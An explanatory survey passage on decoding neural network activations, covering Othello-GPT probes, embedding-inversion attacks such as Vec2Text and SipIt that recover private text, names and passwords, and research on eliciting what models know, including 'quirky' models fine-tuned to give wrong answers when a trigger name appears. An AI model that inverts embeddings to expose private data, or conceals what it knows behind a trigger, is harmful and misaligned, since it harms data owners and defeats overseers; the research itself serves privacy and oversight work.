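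Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with addition. They changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses the board information than the probes' accuracy is. After the edit, the network switched to almost exactly the moves that the rules allow on the new board. Its predictions would have stayed the same if it did not use the information, and would have got worse in no particular way if the edit had merely damaged the activation. The impossible boards are the most convincing case, because the network cannot have learned from its training games which moves follow them.

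The network may have ways to predict legal moves without using the board, and the success of the edits doesn't rule them out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, correct predictions sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 unedited, so the network may have several ways to reach the same prediction.

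An edit can also succeed without using the network's exact direction for a concept. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules, such as normal Othello and a variant in which players remove trapped discs. The directions for the same square and label in these two games had a similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical. Yet editing the variant's board with the directions from normal Othello worked nearly as well as using the variant's own.

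In another pair, both games had the same rules but used different tokens for the squares. The directions from the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98 (randomly shuffled directions reached 0.68). Representations in two transformers can differ by an arbitrary rotation, which makes a direction from one meaningless in the other, and here the same kind of difference appeared within a single network.

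### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Outside board games, researchers can rarely make such precise edits, so they rely more on the probe's accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much of that accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a text, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "walk" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

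Hewitt and Liang subtract one score from the other:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a nonlinear probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe scores 96% and 75%. The linear probe's selectivity is 21 points, compared with 5 for the nonlinear probe, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

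High selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode the property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests, because the control task can differ from the real one in other ways. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so the best possible model for the control only memorises. A probe could therefore have high selectivity just because it is bad at memorising.

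A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of thought will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control removes this advantage by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls.

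Random labels do not show how much of the answer is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures this for Othello with a classifier that never sees the network's activations. The classifier receives a summary of the moves, including who placed each disc and when, but doesn't compute which discs have changed colour. It labels 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Garg's linear probe for the same labels reached 74%, so that accuracy requires no more than a record of who played where.

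Garg then calculates what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy of the simple classifier, and the ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. A nonlinear probe for black and white, at 89% accuracy, covers 45% of the distance from floor to ceiling, and a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs", at 99%, covers 92%. These shares are probably underestimates, because Garg used far less training data than the original experiments. A simple classifier with rough rules for flipping discs would raise the floor and lower the shares. The "mine" and "theirs" result still holds up well, because the probe recovers the part of the board that depends on flips.

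This test gives weaker support to some claims about language models. An earlier team trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's classifier, which used only short strings of words and letters from the conversations, scored 92% to 98%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written those conversations while playing users with the given traits, so the text contained many clues to them. The model may still represent its users' traits, but these probes cannot establish that it does. The evidence from probes for whether a statement is true is stronger, because a classifier given only the wording did little better than chance on most of the datasets.

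### Information that is present but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the part of every activation that lay along the probe's directions, and repeated this with new probes until no probe could do better than guessing. If the network relied on the property, deleting it should change the network's predictions. In experiments on BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, they found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property to predict those words.

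Deletion is easier to apply than the Othello edits because the researcher doesn't need to know what the network should do instead, but its results are harder to interpret. The network's predictions may stay the same because a nonlinear copy of the property survives, or change because the deleted directions also encoded something else. An edit that produces the specific new behaviour the researcher predicted avoids most of this ambiguity.

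Neuroscientists had already met the same difficulty in decoding brain activity. Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, used another team's brain scans of people reading 384 sentences. They trained decoders to predict, from each scan, the vector that a neural network produced for the same sentence. They repeated this with seven networks built for different purposes, including translating into French, finding an image to match a caption and judging whether a text was positive or negative. For each scan, they ranked all 384 sentences by how close their vectors were to the prediction. The best decoders put the right sentence at about position 100, compared with about 192 by chance.

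Decoding beat chance for six of the seven networks, all except the one that judged sentiment. This does not mean that the readers were translating into French and searching for images as they read. Gauthier and Ivanova argue that successful decoding does not show what the brain is computing, how it does so, or which other processes use the result. They call it meaningless to talk about a representation without specifying the mechanisms that use it and the task it serves.

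By this standard, the Othello probes alone established very little, since a probe could read the board accurately however the network used that information, or even if it didn't use it at all. The edits identified one way the network uses it, which is to predict the next move.

### Does the network use the board for anything else?

Later work has mostly confirmed that networks trained on Othello represent the board, but has raised doubts about how generally they use it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared their activations without probes. They could closely match the internal vectors of different models, in some cases with 99% accuracy and without any paired examples. They consider this stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the original probe results.

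It seems weaker in one respect, because networks can have similar representations that don't capture what researchers are looking for. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents represented nearly the same similarities between images, but these had little to do with what the photographs showed. Yuan and Søgaard also find the layout of the board in their models' vectors, which makes this less likely here.

Their models' play gives more reason to doubt that they track the board. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when it had to produce one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time when it had to produce two in a row. If a model tracked the board reliably, one would expect the second move to be about as easy as the first.

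Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained models small amounts of data from new tasks and checked whether they generalised according to the state of the board. Models that almost always made legal Othello moves did not generalise this way. A network may therefore have the board available for predicting moves without drawing on it generally to learn about the game.

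The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games has a more basic problem. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Vafa's team that this version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. In it, Cao, Hindupur and Ba found linear directions that distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn. They have not yet tested whether editing these directions changes how the network plays.

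The championship version may have a coherent board despite the evidence against it, because similar evidence about another network proved misleading. Vafa's team had also trained a transformer on random taxi routes through Manhattan, and the street map they reconstructed from its predicted turns looked nothing like Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the network's next turn usually led there.

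The network's failures occurred because, on long and unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakened and the directions representing other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this interference, the probability of illegal turns fell by between 63% and 90%, depending on the type of failure.

They also repeated the test of whether two routes to the same intersection allow the same continuations, which is similar to the test that the championship version of Othello-GPT had failed. The network failed on 94 of 146 pairs of routes, although its activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in all 146 pairs.

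## Recovering a text from its embedding

The probes on Othello-GPT each recovered one property researchers had chosen in advance. Other decoders recover the entire text that a network received, sometimes including the commas. Their results show how much a decoder can recover from a vector at best, and anyone with the original text can check the recovered text word by word.

An embedding is a single vector of fixed length, often 768 or 1,536 numbers, that a network produces for a whole text. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A search system can store an embedding for each document and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Many organisations send only the embeddings to an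 outside database service and keep the text, assuming that nobody can turn the embeddings back into text.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Their attacker has an embedding e and can send texts to the embedding model φ, but cannot see its weights. The aim is to find the text whose embedding is most similar to e:

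x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every text is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens.

The Vec2Text method uses two trained networks instead. The first writes an initial guess directly from e, and the attacker embeds this guess with φ. The second network takes in both embeddings, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a corrected text. The attacker embeds the new text and repeats the correction for up to 50 rounds. A more thorough version keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to e.

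In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact, with a similarity of 1.00. Vec2Text relies on embedding each guess and comparing the result with the target embedding. In a separate test, it recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that never embedded its guesses recovered 4.2%.

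Morris and colleagues tested the method on GTR-base, an openly available embedding model, and on OpenAI's ada-002. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly.

| Embedding model | Length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002 | about 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002 | about 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

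Exact recovery becomes rare for longer texts, although at 81 tokens the recovered texts still shared most of their words with the originals.

The method also worked on hospital notes, which it had not been trained on. The notes were real, but their names had been removed and other researchers had filled in invented ones. From the embeddings of 32-token extracts, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names and reproduced 26% of the extracts exactly. Its errors could look convincing, as when it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson". It was least accurate on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

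Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the main experiments with the published networks and got nearly the same results, with exact recovery rates of 94% at 32 tokens and 8.1% at 81. They also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 embeddings. But recovery depended heavily on the text length the decoder was trained for. A decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts, compared with 60.9% for one trained for the shorter length.

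Vec2Text can also recover some texts from the embeddings of newer models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained it on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With only five rounds and one candidate, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions, 47.4% of health-related ones and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. The health-related instructions often used stock phrases, so the decoder may have produced some of the wording from patterns learned in training rather than from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the decoder on mismatched embeddings, which would have shown how much of the wording it could produce without the correct embedding.

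Exact recovery relies on fine detail in the vector. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR embeddings, search quality fell by about 2%, but the word-overlap score of the recovered texts fell to 13% of its former value. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding the numbers to eight bits also made recovery much worse but left search almost unchanged. Both tests used decoders trained on exact vectors, so a decoder trained on noisy ones might do better.

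### Different prompts, different vectors

When Vec2Text fails to recover some words, the vector may not contain the information needed to recover them, or the decoder may have failed to find them. For transformers that generate text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the information is almost certainly there. Under the paper's conditions, any two different prompts give different activations at the last position, a property called injectivity.

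Let r(s; θ) be the last position's final activation for prompt s in a network with weights θ. For two prompts s and s′, the squared distance between their activations is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide if h is zero. The proof assumes that every part of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which makes h real-analytic too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Here h can't be zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of causing a collision. A step of gradient descent does not map a region with volume to a set with no volume, so the result also holds after any finite number of training steps.

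The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length and plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, whereas developers usually train with Adam. It also assumes analytic functions, which excludes those that set negative numbers to zero, and exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Someone could also force a collision by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether collisions occur in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several real models and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting them as identical.

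Activations from different prompts can still be too close together for a decoder to tell apart reliably. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions, but its measure of how well models separate prompts could fall substantially when prompts were longer or numbers were heavily rounded.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from left to right. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. Once the first token is known, the activation at the second position depends only on the second token, so SipIt can find it the same way, and it repeats this for the rest of the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 2 million trials, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model,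 SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts in an average of 28 seconds each.

Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method requires the model's weights and the activations at every position in a layer. In theory the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) proposes to call a model invertible only if someone can find and run the inverse in practice, so by that standard proving that the activation identifies the prompt is not enough.

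Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SipIt code on 100 other prompts and also got 100% exact recovery. Their own slower method reached 97.5% on ten-token prompts and failed mostly on common function words. They could detect its errors without the original text by running the model on the recovered text and comparing activations. After a wrong token, the mismatch grew to about ten billion times its usual size by the end of the prompt. Few other decoders can be checked this way, because a description of an activation usually can't be fed back through the network to see whether it reproduces the activation.

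### Translating between embedding spaces

Vec2Text and SipIt both need access to the network that produced the vectors. The reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either that access or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Without either, each model's embeddings look like a private code. For example, the vectors that GTR and IBM's Granite produce for the same text have an average similarity of about zero.

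In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for translating embeddings between models without any texts embedded by both. It starts with a large set of embeddings from an unknown model and another from a known model, made from different texts. It trains networks to carry vectors from one space to the other through a shared space, so that a classifier can't distinguish translated vectors from real ones. A translation could meet this requirement and still turn every text about dogs into one about taxes, so training also requires that a vector translated there and back returns to its starting point, and that similar vectors remain similar. In one test, removing either of these two added requirements made the translations useless.

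They then translated embeddings of new texts and ranked 8,192 candidates by similarity to each translation. For every pair among five text embedding models, the right candidate came first in 82% to 100% of cases. Some pairs shared a base network and their embeddings barely needed translation, but the method also worked for models built on different base networks.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved the same with a transformation that is close to a rotation. The method clusters each model's embeddings, then matches clusters between models by how similar each is to the others in its own model, much as one could match two unlabelled maps by the distances between cities. It then fits a rotation to the matches and refines it. The right candidate came first in 96% to 100% of cases, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor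 for vec2vec.

Arbitrary axes therefore don't make a network's code private. The relationships between its vectors can reveal the rotation that maps them onto another network's vectors, even if nobody has run both networks on the same text. This goes further than *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which needed shared text to compare separately trained transformers.

The evidence is much weaker outside ordinary prose. On medical records, vec2vec put the right candidate first in only 1% to 60% of cases for models with different base networks. The range was 0% to 72% between text models and CLIP, which was trained on images and captions. Text recovered from translated vectors is far from exact. Jha and colleagues applied an inversion method to translated embeddings of 50 company emails, and GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about up to 80% of them, depending on the pair of models.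 This is a lenient standard, as the output for an email listing John's trades mentioned that "future transactions may await John G".

Jha and colleagues conjecture that all networks trained with the same objective on the same type of data converge on a common structure. This is a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that common similarity measures rise with network width and depth. After correction for this effect, most of the evidence for a shared overall geometry disappeared, though models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore measures agreement about relationships separately from agreement about distances.

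The objection does not invalidate the successful translations, but it makes them weaker evidence about other networks. All five text models were trained to place similar texts close together. Agents that invent messages for a game, or models that reason in vectors, share no such objective, and their vectors may represent things that have no counterpart in a network we can already decode.

### What the recovered text leaves out

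Suppose a language model receives the problem "Maya has 3 red marbles and 4 blue ones. She gives away 5. How many are left?" One way to solve it is to add 3 and 4 to get 7, then subtract 5. Text inversion could recover the whole problem, but the recovered text would not include the 7. It would be the same whether the network had computed 7, reached the answer another way, or worked out nothing.

Injectivity can't settle this, because the theorem holds even for random weights, before the network has learned anything. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". The information about the input is indeed present and, in a sense, so is everything that follows from it. *Information-Theoretic Probing* points out that processing a sentence cannot add information about its linguistic properties, so a vector that determines the sentence contains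 exactly as much of that information as the sentence does. By this measure, the activation contains the 7 as soon as it contains the rest of the problem, but so does a sheet of paper with the problem written on it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, identify the same flaw in tests of verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's activations. A verbalizer may recover the input and work out the answer itself.

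The recovered text is also a poor guide to what the model will do. If one model refuses a request and another complies, inverting either model's activations recovers the same request.

Reading an intermediate arithmetic result, such as the 7, requires a decoder aimed at the computation. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the output weights of LLaMA 3.2-3B to the model's internal activations. The intermediate result was the top token for 63.6% of 4,401 prompts.

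Even then, a decoder may be combining traces of the 3 and the 4. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, changed single tokens in prompts and found that every token tested, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace in the activation at the last position. On two-step sums, a standard probe read the intermediate result there with up to 58% accuracy. Merin then took the five positions between the first sum and the token before the answer, and replaced all their activations with those from another problem. If the model had been carrying the intermediate result through these positions, its answer should have changed to match. It did so in at most 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers.

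A value can also affect the model's answer at one position and not at another. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city, a question it can answer without writing the country's name. At the last token, a probe identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, yet replacing the entire activation there did not change the answer. At an earlier position, replacing only the part that encoded the country changed the answer to the new country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did.

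## Finding what a model takes to be true when the labels may be wrong

Researchers could check the Othello probes against the known board and the inversion methods against the original text. A decoder would be most useful where nobody knows the answer, such as whether a model takes its own claim to be true. People then have to supply the decoder's training labels, and it may learn any mistakes they make.

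### The truth or the labeller's answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by choosing among complicated sequences of actions. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each sequence, and people judge the predicted video. Some sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet still produce a reassuring video. A network that predicts this video correctly has presumably computed what will happen to the camera, so that information should be somewhere in its activations, and the problem is how to extract it.

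The obvious method is to train a decoder that takes in the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two different decoders would do well at this. A truthful reader translates what the network has worked out into an answer, while a labeller-predictor predicts what a person watching the video would say. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator. They agree on simple scenes, but if a thief has taken the diamond and the video still shows it in place, the truthful reader answers "no" and the labeller-predictor answers "yes".

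Suppose the labeller answers all 100 training questions correctly. Both decoders then score 100, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on this problem. They repeatedly propose a way to favour the truthful decoder, then look for a case in which that method would fail.

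If 5 of the 100 labels are wrong for a systematic reason, such as a type of fake diamond that always fools the labeller, the truthful reader scores 95 and the labeller-predictor scores 100. Training therefore selects the labeller-predictor. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because with 10,000 questions the scores are 9,500 and 10,000. Testing on new questions doesn't reveal the problem either if the same person labels them.

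Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such errors. They think a training method with some bias towards the truthful reader would still find it despite a few wrong labels. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people consider it clearly worse than an alternative. This doesn't help when the labeller is confident and wrong, so they would train another AI to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, and leave the question out if doubts remain. Developers could also look for the few examples that push training most strongly towards the labeller-predictor, then relabel or discard them.

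The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the truthful reader needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, the rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. If it takes a billion, the rate has to be around 1 in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be achievable with enough "care and paranoia".

### Random and systematic errors

Five random slips would do much less harm than five systematic errors. If the labeller sometimes presses the wrong key, neither the scene nor the labeller's beliefs can be used to predict when. The labeller-predictor then also scores about 95, so the two decoders are tied again unless one of them memorises the slips.

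Random slips also tend to cancel out. If three people label every question and each slips independently 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if fake diamonds fool all three people on the same 5% of questions, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates how random and systematic label errors affect a classifier that learns from labels written by a language model. With 3.5% of the labels replaced at random, the classifier lost about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. When the wrong label was always the option most easily confused with the right one, it lost about 1.3 points. The gap is large, though both figures are approximate because they are interpolated from runs with more noise.

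*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) observes that much of the machine-learning literature treats labelling errors as random, although other fields have long known that they often depend on the difficulty of the item and the reliability of the labeller. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) similarly predicts that random human slips will be easy to fix and that errors on difficult examples will be harder. The errors on difficult examples matter most here, because people would use such a decoder mainly on questions they find difficult.

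### A search that uses no labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the problem by using no labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They reasoned that few other things a model represents would have this property.

The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text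 and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average of this loss over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by shrinking as the smaller probability approaches zero. Answering 0.5 twice gives a loss of 0 + 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

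To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But a probe that swaps true and false has about the same loss, so CCS finds a direction without determining which end means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy, which requires some labels.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

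Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. Most models answered about as well as before, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers that contradicted what it represented as true. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

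### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − h]², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its outputs depend only on whether the question has the chosen property.

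The proof shows only that such a probe exists. For a given model, it may not be a linear probe, and training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

In one of them, which asked whether a film review was positive or negative, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at judging the reviews. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and many of these sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, but the probe has to give them opposite answers, so a direction for "banana" alone would not have been enough. The probe must have used a combination of the added word and the label, much as a disc's colour in Othello combines whose disc it is with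 whose turn it is.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than the model's representation of what Alice believes.

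Another experiment makes this explanation less likely, at least in general. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so there was no word to match. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics.

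Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency checks to have the same problem. A model that predicts text by many people benefits from representing what each of them believes, and those beliefs are often as consistent as the truth. They include the beliefs of a labeller, so a method that uses no labels might still find the labeller-predictor.

Although its loss doesn't single out truth, CCS probably did well at first because truth was the most prominent difference left between the paired texts. Burns and colleagues found that principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction of greatest variation and ignores logic, reached 70.1%, and Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA mostly gave the same answers as CCS.

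*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that distractions such as the added words stand out less. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran a limited test of this method in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and found that it did not change their conclusions.

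They tested a range of methods on more realistic distractions, mostly with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the proposed solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On public statements that fact-checkers had rated, nearly every method meant to identify factual correctness tracked political leaning more closely than correctness.

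Canavan and colleagues tested a probe trained on correct labels for easy questions, statements that one number is larger than another, and it too followed the political leaning. When nearly all the available examples were safe, this probe told safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the smaller model, the probe reached only 0.67.

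Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. They had the right answers, so they could see that a method had found political leaning. On questions that people can't answer, the same output would look like a success.

Methods that use no labels can still do better than bad labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't read activations, but looks for a set of answers that fit together according to the model's own predictions. On a task that models do much better than people, it reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. Five human labellers reached about 60%, although their labels were perfectly consistent. The method did no better than guessing on another task, where the right answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. It seems to work when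 the wanted concept is already prominent in the model, which is hard to establish without knowing some of the answers.

### Models that err when Bob is in the prompt

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that give wrong answers despite having the right ones, so that they could test decoders on them. They fine-tuned each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a specific mistake when "Bob" appeared. For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another answers according to whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not"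 or "never".

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the true answer and the model's output agree, so the training labels could not show which of the two a probe had learned to predict. This ambiguity resembles the one between the truthful reader and the labeller-predictor, except that the alternative to the truth is the model's output instead of a person's answer. They then tested what the probes predicted on prompts with Bob.

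Their measure, like Garg's for the Othello probes, is the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a probe recovers, here in AUROC. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method, a probe trained with labels on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap. In a stricter test, this probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and evaluated on Bob's hardest. It recovered about 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

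In these models, probes on middle layers mostly matched the truth, while probes on late layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. This makes sense if the model first computes the right answer and then replaces it with the one it has learned to give.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Since it needs no labels, it can also train on the difficult and untruthful examples, but this reduced the share to 15%. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, mixing question formats reduced its share from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

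These results are encouraging for probes trained with labels, but all the labels were correct, so Mallen and colleagues tested the case in which both decoders score 100, not the one in which the truthful reader scores 95. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules, and the model made them whenever his name appeared. A model that had learned to mislead people for its own reasons might organise the information differently.

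### Truth probes on new kinds of text

A probe can also fail just because new text differs from its training data, even when there is no distraction or wrong label. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. From the fourth layer onwards, they were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated versions of those statements, probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, so they systematically called true statements false and vice versa. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An AUROC near zero shows that the probe has found something closely related to truth, but the relation reverses when the word "not" appears.

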